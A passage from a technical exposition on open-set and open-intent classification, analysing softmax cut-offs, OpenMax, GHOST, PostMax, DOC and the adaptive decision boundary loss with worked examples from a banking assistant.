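A softmax cut-off of 0.95 rejects only the strip between −1.47 and 1.47 and accepts everything outside it, however far away. Raising the cut-off makes this worse. At 0.999, the strip extends to 3.45 on either side of zero, so the classifier rejects every training message but still accepts an infinite region beyond them. The maximum logit has the same problem here because it equals the distance from zero.

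A cut-off of 1 on the distance to the nearer mean accepts exactly the two ranges that contain the training messages, a total length of 4. Any finite cut-off $r$ accepts a total length of at most $4r$, so the accepted region is always bounded.

The problem doesn't depend on having only two classes or one feature. Van den Bergh and colleagues derive a length beyond which a feature vector is certain to get a high softmax probability, ignoring any constant terms in the logits. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits for a vector of length 1 in a given direction, the top probability exceeds $1-\epsilon$ once

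$$\lVert \varphi \rVert > \frac{\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \ln(K-1)}{\delta}$$

With $K = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 2$, this gives 1.47, as in the example. With $K = 19$, $\delta = 1$ and the same $\epsilon$, it gives 5.8. Adding classes moves the boundary outwards, but the accepted region beyond it is still unbounded.

Real inputs may never reach the far end of such a region, since pixel values are limited and so are the features a network computes from them. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, concede this in theory but point to fooling images, artificial pictures that an algorithm optimises until a network labels them confidently. Many are unrecognisable to people. One had a softmax probability of 1.00 for "baseball", which their method, OpenMax, reduced to 0.00.

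### OpenMax's Weibull fit

OpenMax measures how unusual an input's whole set of logits is for the class it most resembles. A photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to raise the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. Bendale and Boult therefore average the logit vectors of each class's correctly classified training images to get a typical pattern for that class. They then measure each of those images' distance from its class mean and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 per class in their experiments. The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance into a probability that the input is an outlier.

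For a new input, OpenMax removes part of each of the few highest logits. It removes more when the outlier probability is higher, and less for lower-ranked classes. The removed amounts are summed to give the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and softmax is then applied to all $K+1$ classes.

In the mortgage example, suppose OpenMax revises only the top logit, for exchange rates, with an outlier probability of 0.9. That logit falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and the unknown class receives the other 1.8. The new probabilities are 0.10 for lost card, 0.25 for failed top-up, 0.11 for exchange rate and 0.55 for unknown, so the assistant rejects the question. If the unknown class had received less, the assistant could have predicted "failed top-up" instead. OpenMax can therefore change the predicted label, unlike the other scores here.

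OpenMax rejects an input if "unknown" has the highest probability, but it still needs an ordinary cut-off to reject inputs whose highest probability is too low. Bendale and Boult keep the cut-off because an unseen kind of fish can produce roughly the same activation pattern as a known shark, only weaker, and its image may be close enough to the shark class mean to pass the distance test.

The proof that OpenMax bounds open-space risk relies on a distance that keeps growing as an input moves away. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean and cosine distance, but the version that van den Bergh and colleagues tested uses cosine distance alone, so the bound no longer holds. The Weibull fit is also fragile because it uses so few examples. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *GHOST* that a single outlier or mislabelled image can dominate it.

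### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

A single mean describes a class poorly if its examples form several clusters. Nearest-neighbour scores use the training examples directly instead. Bhatti and colleagues average the distances to the five closest examples. If we average only the two closest, and the three lost-card messages are at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3), a mortgage question at (6, 1) scores 4.6 and a new lost-card message at (2, 4) scores 1.0.

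The same distance can mean different things in different classes. Customers may report a lost card in much the same words but describe a failed top-up in dozens of ways. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how crowded the space is around an input with how crowded it is around the input's neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{average density around the neighbours of } x}{\text{density around } x}$$

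Density here is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If a message is at distance 2 from its neighbours and they are at distance 0.5 from theirs, the factor is about 4, which marks the message as an outlier. If the neighbours are also at distance 2 from theirs, the factor is about 1 and the message looks ordinary. *TEXTOIR*, which presents a software platform for detecting and grouping new intents, describes a method called DeepUnk that first trains the network to separate the known intents more widely, then uses this factor to find outliers and treats them as unknown.

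Another correction is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to a class mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. All three scores grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data, so any finite cut-off bounds the accepted region. Preprocessing the features can remove this bound. Bhatti and colleagues subtract the overall mean and then scale every vector to length 1 before computing the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. Only the direction from the overall mean then affects the scores, so the accepted region is an unbounded cone, as with cosine similarity.

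### PostMax and GHOST

Two recent methods use the length of the feature vector. PostMax, by Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, divides the highest logit by that length:

$$\hat z = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert \varphi \rVert}$$

The reason for dividing the maximum logit by the feature length is empirical. In one network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, images of one class had an average feature length of 3.48. Images from five other datasets that the network had wrongly assigned to that class averaged between 5.26 and 5.92. After the division, the mean score was 2.64 for the true images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the others. Multiplying the mean scores by the average lengths suggests raw logits of about 8 to 10 in every group, so a cut-off on the maximum logit alone would have separated them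 poorly.

PostMax then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a model for values above a high threshold, to the divided logits of correctly classified training images. An input's score is the probability, under this distribution, of a value no higher than its own divided logit. This step puts scores between 0 and 1 but never reverses the order of two inputs, so the separation of known from unseen inputs must come from the division.

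Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern, with shorter vectors for unseen inputs. In that case, dividing by length raises the scores of unseen inputs relative to those of known inputs. Yet van den Bergh and colleagues found that PostMax helped even in ImageNet networks whose vectors were shorter for unseen images, so the original explanation is at best incomplete. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of PostMax's four authors, later reported that some known classes have shorter vectors than unseen inputs and others have longer ones. Its method compares each input with the mean of its predicted class, using the features both before and after the network multiplies them by that class's weights.

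GHOST also adapts to the predicted class $k$. For each feature $d$ it stores the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ over the class's correctly classified training images. A new input has the score

$$\gamma = \frac{z_k}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_{d} \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}}$$

The sum $s$ adds up, over all features, how many standard deviations the input lies from the mean. An unusually long vector increases $s$, as does any other departure from the class's normal values. The method needs little storage: for one of the networks, which has 1,280 features, 1,000 classes need 2.56 million numbers, whereas a nearest-neighbour method that kept all 1.28 million training vectors would need about 1.6 billion.

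GHOST assumes that each feature follows a Gaussian distribution within each class. In a test of 1.28 million combinations of class and feature, 2.79% departed significantly from a Gaussian distribution. Rabinowitz and colleagues regard this as consistent with 95% confidence. But they had applied a correction designed to make even one false alarm unlikely, so some 36,000 departures show that many features are not Gaussian. The score uses only means and standard deviations, so it can still be useful without the assumption.

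With a low enough cut-off, both methods accept an unbounded region of open space. Far out in a fixed direction, the logit and the length both grow in proportion to distance, so PostMax's ratio levels off instead of falling to zero, and GHOST's ratio does the same. In the one-feature example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the GHOST score is 0.5 at the inner edge of the lost-card class, 1.5 at the outer edge and 0.63 at $x = 10$, and it approaches 0.5 from above as $x$ grows. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts values up to 12, but a cut-off of 0.5, low enough to keep all the lost-card messages, accepts everything from 1 upwards. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that GHOST is consistent with open-set theory because a larger $s$ lowers the score, but they overlook that the logit grows too. This may matter little in practice, since the misclassified images in the PostMax study had vectors less than twice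 as long as those of the known class.

### Choosing the cut-off

Any of these scores can be combined with several kinds of cut-off, which differ in the data they require.

| Rule | Data needed | Number of cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, such as 0.5 | None | One |
| DOC's Gaussian rule | Training examples of each known class | One per class |
| Quantile of known scores | Held-out examples of known classes | One, or one per class |
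| Tuning on known unknowns | Held-out known examples and known unknowns | Usually one |

The effect of a fixed cut-off of 0.5 depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the top softmax probability is never below 0.5, so the rule rejects nothing. With 150 classes, a correct prediction may fall below 0.5 because several similar intents share the probability.

In *DOC* (2017), a method for text, Shu, Xu and Liu replace softmax with a separate sigmoid output for each class and set a cut-off for each. The outputs need not sum to 1, so all of them can be low at once. For each class, the rule takes the scores $p_i$ of its $n_k$ training examples and treats them as the lower half of a Gaussian distribution centred on 1. It reflects every score about 1, so that 0.9 gets a partner at 1.1, and computes the standard deviation of the combined set:

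$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i (1-p_i)^2}, \qquad \theta_k = \max(0.5,\; 1 - 3\sigma_k)$$

The rule labels an input unknown if its score for every class falls below that class's cut-off. Training scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give a standard deviation of 0.094 and a cut-off of 0.72. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give a cut-off of 0.18, so the minimum of 0.5 applies instead. The rule needs no examples of unseen classes, but it relies on training scores. If a network has nearly memorised its training messages, their scores cluster near 1 and the cut-off may be too strict for new messages. The rule also doesn't bound open space, because DOC's sigmoid outputs have the same weakness as Jang and Kim's.

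A quantile rule uses messages held out from training instead. To keep 95% of known messages, an engineer sorts the scores of, say, 200 held-out messages and puts the cut-off just above the tenth lowest. This controls the rate of false rejections, and a small correction gives a statistical guarantee on that rate. It doesn't control false acceptances, which depend on the scoring method. On NINCO, a set of images chosen to contain none of the ImageNet classes, a cut-off that kept 95% of known images accepted 47% of the NINCO images with GHOST and 65% with softmax.

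Bendale and Boult considered a similar rule for OpenMax, setting the cut-off to keep 90% of the training data. They decided against it because the right cut-off depends on what the unseen inputs are like. Instead, they tuned OpenMax's settings, including its cut-off, on training images and a sample of images from other classes.

Cruz and colleagues turn such tuning into an explicit calculation. They choose the cut-off that maximises

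$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha\,\text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - \text{FPR}(\theta)\big)$$

on known validation images and known unknowns, where $\alpha$ is the expected share of known inputs or the importance given to them. In the bank's test the correct classification rate was 0.70 and the false positive rate 0.20, which gives 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose a stricter cut-off changes the rates to 0.60 and 0.05. It wins at $\alpha = 0.5$, with 0.775. If 90% of messages concern known intents, the original cut-off wins by 0.71 to 0.635.

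The result also depends on how closely the known unknowns resemble the unseen classes the model later meets. In one experiment, Cruz and colleagues tuned the cut-off on classes quite unlike those of ImageNet, then tested it on more similar ones. PostMax separated known from unseen images better than softmax, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73, but its accuracy at the chosen cut-off was lower, at 0.634 against 0.673, because its cut-off transferred less well.

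A single cut-off can also affect classes unequally, because some classes have lower scores than others even when the network labels them correctly. With a cut-off that accepted 10% of the NINCO images, the standard deviation of the correct classification rate across classes was 45% of its mean for softmax and 21% for GHOST. Using a separate cut-off for each class addresses this directly, but each cut-off must then be set from the examples of one class.

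### Cut-offs learned by a loss

The adaptive decision boundary (ADB) of Zhang and colleagues also has a separate cut-off for each class. They too call their method post-processing, because it doesn't change the trained network. *TEXTOIR* lists ADB and DeepUnk as "geometrical" methods, and softmax thresholds, DOC and OpenMax as "threshold-based". These groups overlap, because OpenMax measures distances and ADB has thresholds.

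ADB uses the distance to a class's centroid as its score and the class's radius as the cut-off. An engineer could set that radius with a quantile rule, for instance at the distance that contains 95% of held-out lost-card messages, and so choose the level of rejection explicitly. But ADB learns each radius by minimising a loss on the training examples, so the form of the loss determines how many known messages fall outside the boundary.

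## How does the adaptive decision boundary learn a radius for each class?

ADB first trains a network to learn features that separate the known classes. It then freezes those features and fits a radius around each class centroid. Zhang and colleagues use no messages from unseen classes in either stage.

### Features and centroids

The network is BERT with one added layer. BERT turns each word or word fragment of a message into a vector of 768 numbers, and ADB averages these vectors. The added layer multiplies the average by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the feature vector $\varphi_i$ of message $i$.

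In the first stage, a linear classifier computes the logits from this vector, and training minimises the softmax loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A lost-card message with $p = 0.66$ adds 0.42 to the sum, and one with $p = 0.9$ adds 0.11. Training changes only the classifier, the added layer and the last of BERT's 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues chose this plain loss so that the results would reflect the boundaries rather than specially trained features.

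ADB then computes the centroid $c_k$ of each class $k$ from its training messages. It no longer needs the linear classifier, because it assigns labels by distance to the centroids. A message can therefore receive a known label other than the one with the highest logit.

The features and centroids now stay fixed, so each training message has a fixed distance to the centroid of its own class $y_i$:

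$$d_i = \lVert \varphi_i - c_{y_i} \rVert$$

With 19 known intents, the method has only 19 radii left to learn, and each depends only on the distances within its own class.

### A positive radius from a free parameter

A radius must be positive, but gradient descent can move a parameter below zero. ADB therefore trains a free parameter $\hat\Delta_k$ for each class and computes the radius $\Delta_k$ from it with the softplus function:

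$$\Delta_k = \ln\left(1 + e^{\hat\Delta_k}\right)$$

A parameter of −3 gives a radius of 0.05, 0 gives 0.69 and 5 gives 5.01. The function is smooth, always positive and nearly linear for large values, so the radius can grow as large as needed. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from *Video Face Clustering with Unknown Number of Clusters* (2019), in which Tapaswi, Law and Fidler train a network to place each person's face images in a ball. Their balls all share one trainable radius, whereas ADB learns a separate radius for each class.

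The parameters start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, which puts about 95% of the initial radii between 0.13 and 2.13. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves, the radii start small and grow until they level off.

### The boundary loss and its gradient

Zhang and colleagues begin with the aim that every training message should lie within its class's ball, so that $d_i \le \Delta_{y_i}$. The loss they minimise is different:

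$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\delta_i\,(d_i - \Delta_{y_i}) + (1-\delta_i)\,(\Delta_{y_i} - d_i)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if message $i$ lies outside its ball and 0 if it lies inside or exactly on the boundary. The first term is the distance from an outside message to the boundary, and the second is the same distance for an inside message. Only one term applies to each message, so the loss is the average of $|d_i - \Delta_{y_i}|$.

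Gradient descent then updates each parameter with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\hat\Delta_k \leftarrow \hat\Delta_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_b}{\partial \hat\Delta_k}$$

Enlarging the radius by a small amount lowers the loss of each outside message by that amount and raises the loss of each inside message by the same amount. The derivatives are therefore −1 and +1. Zhang and colleagues give the gradient as

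$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_b}{\partial \hat\Delta_k} = \frac{\sum_{i} [y_i = k]\,(-1)^{\delta_i}}{\sum_{i} [y_i = k]} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\Delta_k}}$$

where $[y_i = k]$ is 1 for messages of class $k$ and 0 for all others. The last factor is the slope of softplus. If $n_{\text{in}}$ messages of the class lie inside the ball and $n_{\text{out}}$ outside, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_b}{\partial \hat\Delta_k} = \frac{n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\Delta_k}}$$

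Each update to the radius depends only on how many of the class's messages lie inside and outside the ball, so a message far outside has the same effect as one just outside. The radius stops changing when the two counts are equal, which happens when the radius equals the median distance of the class's messages from the class center.

The published gradient divides by the number of messages in class $k$, but differentiating the published loss gives a denominator of $N$, the number of messages in all classes. The sign and the balance point are the same either way, so the difference affects only the size of the steps. It matters even less with Adam, which Zhang and colleagues use at a learning rate of 0.05, because Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

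Small batches make the counts noisy. Zhang and colleagues train on 128 messages at a time, so a class averages about seven messages per batch when 19 intents are known, and little more than one when three quarters of Larson and colleagues' 150 intents are known. A class with no messages in the batch keeps its radius. If a class has only one message, the fraction in the gradient is +1 or −1, as if the whole class lay on the same side of the boundary as that message.

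### A few updates by hand

Suppose the bank has five lost-card messages, at distances of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.2 and 4.0 from their centroid. The parameter starts at 0, and each update uses all five messages. The example uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 so that the steps are large enough to see.

| Update | Parameter | Radius | Inside | Outside | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
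| 1 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1 | 4 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1 | 4 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 2 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 2 | 3 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 3 | 2 | +0.16 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 2 | 3 | −0.15 |

At the first update, only the message at 0.5 is inside. The fraction is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 and the softplus slope is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.30 and the parameter rises by 0.30. Growth slows once the message at 1.0 is also inside. At the eighth update the radius has passed 1.5, leaving three messages inside and two outside, so the next update reduces it. The radius then oscillates around 1.5, and a smaller learning rate would make the oscillations smaller.

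Enclosing all five messages would have required a radius of 4.0. If the farthest message were at a distance of 5.0 instead, the loss would be higher, but every row of the table would be the same.

In *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) extend ADB to DA-ADB. They keep the loss and the gradient formula but explain the balance differently. They say the boundary moves inward when the inside messages' distances to the boundary add up to more than the outside messages' distances, and outward when they add up to less. In fact, the direction depends only on how many messages are inside and how many are outside. The eighth update is a counterexample to their explanation. The inside distances add up to 1.76 and the outside distances to 3.03, so the boundary should expand, but the gradient is positive and the boundary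 shrinks.

### What pulls the boundary inward

Zhang and colleagues interpret the two terms of the loss as empirical risk and open-space risk. A known message outside its ball would be wrongly rejected, adding to the empirical risk, so the ball should expand. A known message inside the ball is evidence that the ball may be larger than necessary and could admit unseen messages. This would add to the open-space risk, so the ball should contract.

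The first half of this interpretation is sound, although the gradient counts errors regardless of their size. The second half is much weaker, because the inward pull comes from known messages that the system handles correctly. The message at 0.5 is well inside its class, and accepting it involves no open space under any usual definition, yet it pulls the boundary inward at every update in the table. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* describes the ADB loss as using known samples inside the boundary as negative samples, a role normally reserved for examples the boundary should exclude.

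The loss does not measure volume, distance to other classes, or where unseen messages might lie. The lost-card radius would settle near 1.5 whether the nearest other intent was 3 or 300 away. In the extreme value machine, by contrast, balls grow when other known classes are distant. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*. They argue that even if many unseen messages fall inside a ball, ADB cannot shrink it in response.

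The loss also lacks the weight $\lambda_r$ that Scheirer and colleagues put on empirical risk. A message inside the boundary always cancels the effect of one outside it on the radius, so a bank that considers false acceptances worse than needless rejections can't adjust the loss to reflect that.

### Two rules for classifying a new message

After training, ADB rejects a new message with feature vector $\varphi$ only if it lies outside every ball:

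$$\hat y = \begin{cases} \text{unseen} & \text{if } \lVert \varphi - c_k \rVert > \Delta_k \text{ for every known class } k \\ \arg\min_k \lVert \varphi - c_k \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DA-ADB reverses the order. It first finds the nearest centroid, then rejects the message if it lies outside that class's ball, even if it lies inside another class's ball.

The two rules usually agree, but they can give different results when classes have different radii. Suppose "lost card" has its centroid at (2, 4) and a radius of 1, while "failed top-up" has its centroid at (6, 4) and a radius of 2.8. The balls do not overlap. A new message at (3.5, 4) is 1.5 from the lost-card centroid, outside that ball, and 2.5 from the failed top-up centroid, inside that one. ADB's rule accepts the message because one ball contains it, then labels it "lost card" because that centroid is nearer, even though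 the message is outside the lost-card ball. DA-ADB's rule rejects the message.

Neither rule chooses "failed top-up", although the message falls inside only that class's boundary. Choosing the class with the smallest ratio of distance to radius would give "failed top-up", since its ratio is 0.89 and the ratio for "lost card" is 1.5. Xu and colleagues use such a ratio in their gate, but only to accept or reject a message, which passes if its smallest ratio over all balls is at most 1.

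The two rules can disagree only because each class has its own radius. If all classes had the same radius, a message inside any ball would also be inside the ball of its nearest centroid, since that centroid is at least as close. The conflict therefore cannot arise in Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, which uses the same distance cut-off for every class mean.

DA-ADB's rule is the stricter one. Any message it accepts would also pass ADB's rule, with the same label. For messages on which they disagree, the better rule depends on the true class:

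| True class of the message at (3.5, 4) | ADB's rule: "lost card" | DA-ADB's rule: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Lost card | Correct | Needless rejection |
| Failed top-up | Wrong label | Needless rejection |
| Unseen | False acceptance | Correct |

Later work by Liu and colleagues keeps the original rule. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* replaces the balls with ellipsoids but checks only the class with the nearest centroid, on the reasoning that a message outside that ellipsoid is very probably outside all of them. The example shows that this isn't guaranteed, and it is most likely to fail when a wide class is next to a narrow one.

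### How DA-ADB changes the features

DA-ADB leaves the boundary loss alone and changes the first stage, so that the network pays more attention to messages that lie between two classes. For each training message it measures the distance $d_a$ to the nearest centroid and $d_b$ to the next nearest, and computes a distance-aware coefficient:

$$\gamma_i = e^{\,d_b - d_a}$$

The coefficient $\gamma_i$ is 1 when the message is equally close to the two centroids, and grows as the message gets closer to one than to the other. DA-ADB multiplies the feature vector $\varphi_i$ by this coefficient to get $u_i = \gamma_i \varphi_i$, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta-embedding. A message that is easy to classify therefore gets a longer vector than a hard one.

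An ordinary cosine classifier would ignore this change, because it compares only the directions of vectors. DA-ADB's version keeps some information about length by first compressing it to a value between 0 and 1. The logit for class $k$ is

$$z_k = \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert u_i \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert u_i \rVert^2} \cdot \cos(u_i, w_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the learned weight vector of the class and $\alpha$ is a constant, set to 4. Training then minimises the softmax loss on these logits.

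Two messages can have different losses even if both feature vectors have length 1 and point in the ideal direction, exactly along the weight vector of the correct class. Suppose the easy message is 0.2 from its nearest centroid and 1.2 from the next, so its coefficient is 2.72 and its logit is 3.52. The hard message is 0.7 and 0.8 away, so its coefficient is 1.11 and its logit is 2.20. With 19 known classes and all other logits at 0, the probability of the correct class is 0.65 for the easy message and 0.33 for the hard one, which gives losses of 0.43 and 1.10. Training can reduce the hard message's loss by moving it away from the second centroid.

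This mechanism depends on the feature vectors being short. For a vector of length 10, the compressed length is at least 0.99 whatever the coefficient, so easy and hard messages get almost the same logits. "Easy" also refers only to the gap between the two distances, so a lost-card message right beside the top-up centroid counts as easy, even though it gets a high logit for the wrong class and therefore a large loss.

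The constant $\alpha$ limits the logits to between −4 and 4, which prevents the classifier from becoming very confident. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 2 to 64. Larger values sometimes improved accuracy when 25% of the classes were known, but made it drop rapidly when 75% were known. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger values make the classes tighter, and so the boundaries too, which then reject too many known messages when most classes are known.

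In two-dimensional plots of the BANKING77 test messages, the known intents form more compact groups after distance-aware training, and messages with unseen intents are less scattered among them. The plots use t-SNE, which keeps similar vectors close together but distorts larger distances, so they can't show how well a ball fits each class. The benchmark scores are more informative, and DA-ADB's advantage there is mainly when few classes are known.

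The coefficient and the cosine classifier are used only to train the network. DA-ADB computes the final centroids and radii from the plain feature vectors $\varphi_i$, with the same softplus function and loss as ADB. Better features can reduce the distances within a class and so shrink its ball, but the numbers of points inside and outside the ball still determine the final radius.

### Swapped names for the two risks

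Both papers swap the names of the two risks when they discuss shrinking or enlarging the learned radii. In the original ADB paper, Zhang and colleagues write that "overcompact decision boundaries will increase the open space risk" because more known messages are rejected, and they attribute the errors of overly loose boundaries to empirical risk. The DA-ADB paper repeats both statements almost word for word.

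By the standard definitions, a tight boundary raises the empirical risk, and a loose one raises the open-space risk. Bendale and Boult define the risks this way, and the ADB paper cites them for the idea of balancing the two.

The mistake is only in the wording and doesn't affect the algorithm or the experiments, because both papers use the names correctly when they derive the loss and when they describe how the radii grow during training. But an engineer who followed the mistaken sentences to reduce open-space risk would enlarge the balls, and the assistant would accept more questions about mortgages.

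## Which balance of the two risks does this loss strike?

At the minimum of the loss, the ADB radius is the median distance of a class's training messages, so about half of every known class lies outside its boundary. If new messages were spread in the same way, the bank's assistant would reject about half of all reports of a lost card. But Zhang and colleagues published results that are too good for a system that rejects half of its known messages.

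### Why the minimum is at the median

For a class with $n$ training messages at distances $d_i$ from the centroid, the loss as a function of the radius $\Delta$ is

$$L(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - \Delta|$$

Let $C(\Delta)$ be the coverage, the fraction of these messages that lie inside the ball. Each inside message contributes +1 to the average and each outside message −1, so the slope of the loss is

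$$C(\Delta) - \big(1 - C(\Delta)\big) = 2\,C(\Delta) - 1$$

The slope is negative while coverage is below one half and positive once it is above. Coverage never falls as the radius grows, so the loss has no higher local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. With an odd number of messages at different distances, the loss is lowest when the radius equals the middle distance. With an even number, every radius between the two middle distances gives the same minimum loss.

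The published gradient agrees with this, since its fraction of inside minus outside messages is the same quantity $2C - 1$.

Suppose the bank has nine lost-card messages at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 4.0.

| Radius | Messages inside | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 9 | 0.87 |
| 1.6 | 5 of 9 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 7 of 9 | 0.67 |
| 2.4 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| 4.0 | 9 of 9 | 2.13 |

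The optimum is 1.6. Five messages count as inside, including one exactly on the boundary. The ball that contains all nine messages has a loss almost four times as high as the optimum, and the ball with one message has a slightly lower loss than the ball with eight.

### Unequal weights give other coverages

Half coverage follows from giving the two terms equal weight. With a weight of $a$ on outside messages and $b$ on inside ones, the loss becomes

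$$L_{a,b}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a\,\max(d_i - \Delta,\,0) + b\,\max(\Delta - d_i,\,0)\Big]$$

Statisticians call this the pinball loss and use it to estimate quantiles. Its slope is $b\,C - a\,(1 - C)$, which is zero when

$$C = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Nine messages cannot give a coverage of exactly 80%, so the optimum is the smallest radius that reaches at least the target.

| Weights, outside to inside | Target coverage | Best radius | Messages inside |
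|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 2.0 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 8 of 9 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 4.0 | 9 of 9 |

A radius just below 2.4 leaves seven messages inside the ball and two outside. With outside messages weighted 4 to 1, the outward pull is 8 and the inward pull is 7, so the ball grows. Just above 2.4, eight messages are inside and one is outside, so the inward pull is 8 and the outward pull is 4, and the ball shrinks.

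The ratio $a/b$ corresponds to the weight $\lambda_r$ in Scheirer and colleagues' objective, and a coverage of 95% requires a ratio of 19. However, the ratio doesn't represent how bad one of the bank's two kinds of error is relative to the other, because $b$ penalises correctly accepted messages. An engineer who considers a false acceptance four times as bad as a needless rejection therefore cannot simply use that factor of four to set $a/b$.

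High coverage also makes the radius depend on the few most distant messages. If a mislabeled message at 40 replaced the one at 4.0, the equal-weight radius would still be 1.6, but the radius at 19 to 1 would rise to 40. Larson and colleagues' dataset of 150 intents, which later papers call OOS, has 100 training messages per intent in the usual split, so a 95% boundary depends on only about five of them. The median is much more stable, which is an advantage of ADB's equal weights, although Zhang and colleagues do not make this argument for them.

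### The link to one-class methods

Anomaly detection methods have long treated the fraction of data left outside the boundary as an explicit choice. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) look for a simple region that excludes a new point from the same distribution with probability at most $\nu$, a value chosen beforehand. Their method became known as the one-class support vector machine.

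A later method uses a ball, which makes the comparison with ADB easier. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a network to map normal examples into a small ball around a fixed centre $c$. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, they minimise

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; \lVert \varphi_i - c\rVert^2 - R^2\big)$$

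The first term penalises the size of the ball, and the second penalises each example outside it. If the features are fixed, raising $R^2$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $1/(\nu n)$ times that amount from the second for every example outside. The two effects cancel when $\nu n$ examples are outside. Because $\nu n$ may not be a whole number, the exact result is that at most a fraction $\nu$ of the examples lies outside the ball and at least a fraction $\nu$ lies on its surface or outside it.

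The ADB loss has the same form. An absolute difference satisfies $|d - \Delta| = \Delta - d + 2\max(d - \Delta, 0)$, so, writing $\bar d$ for the mean distance,

$$L(\Delta) = \Delta + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\; d_i - \Delta) - \bar d$$

The mean distance doesn't depend on the radius, so it doesn't affect the optimum. The factor $2/n$ replaces $1/(\nu n)$, so $\nu = 0.5$, and for general weights $\nu = b/(a+b)$. ADB uses distances where Ruff and colleagues use squared distances, but squaring doesn't change the order of the messages or how many fall outside. With its features frozen, ADB therefore fits one such ball to each known class, at $\nu = 0.5$.

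That value is strange for labelled data. Ruff and colleagues describe $\nu$ as a way to include a prior belief about the fraction of outliers in the training set, and few engineers would expect half of the messages labelled "lost card" to be outliers.

### A penalty on the radius

The rearranged loss allows a more charitable reading of what Zhang and colleagues call open-space risk. The inward pull has the same total effect as a plain penalty on the radius combined with a double penalty on messages outside the ball. The radius penalty favours smaller balls and avoids the practical problem with using volume in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

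The loss still does not measure open space. Moving the lost-card radius from 1.6 to 2.4 adds 0.31 to the loss whether the feature space has 2 dimensions or 768, but the volume of the ball grows by a factor of 2.25 in 2 dimensions and about $10^{135}$ in 768. A low loss also does not indicate a tight class. If all the messages were exactly 100 from their centroid, a radius of 100 would give a loss of zero. Three messages at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would give a loss of at least 0.27, although their ball is far smaller.

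The loss does not take unseen messages into account. Suppose nine mortgage questions lie at a distance of 1.7 from the lost-card centroid. A radius of 1.6 then produces four errors, all needless rejections, while a radius of 4.0 produces nine false acceptances. If the mortgage questions lie at a distance of 5 instead, the smaller radius still produces four errors and the larger one none. The loss is 0.58 for the smaller radius and 2.13 for the larger in both cases, so minimising it selects the smaller radius in both, even though the larger one makes fewer errors in the second.

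### The reported scores require more than half coverage

In the ADB paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the learned boundaries "effectively surround most of the known intent samples". They also say the radii grow until they contain most of the known messages, when open-space risk stops them. However, the loss does not push the radii to keep growing once they contain half of those messages.

Their results nevertheless support the description better than the derivation does. If a system rejects half of the messages in every known class, recall on those classes cannot exceed 0.5. Even with perfect precision, F1 could then be at most

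$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

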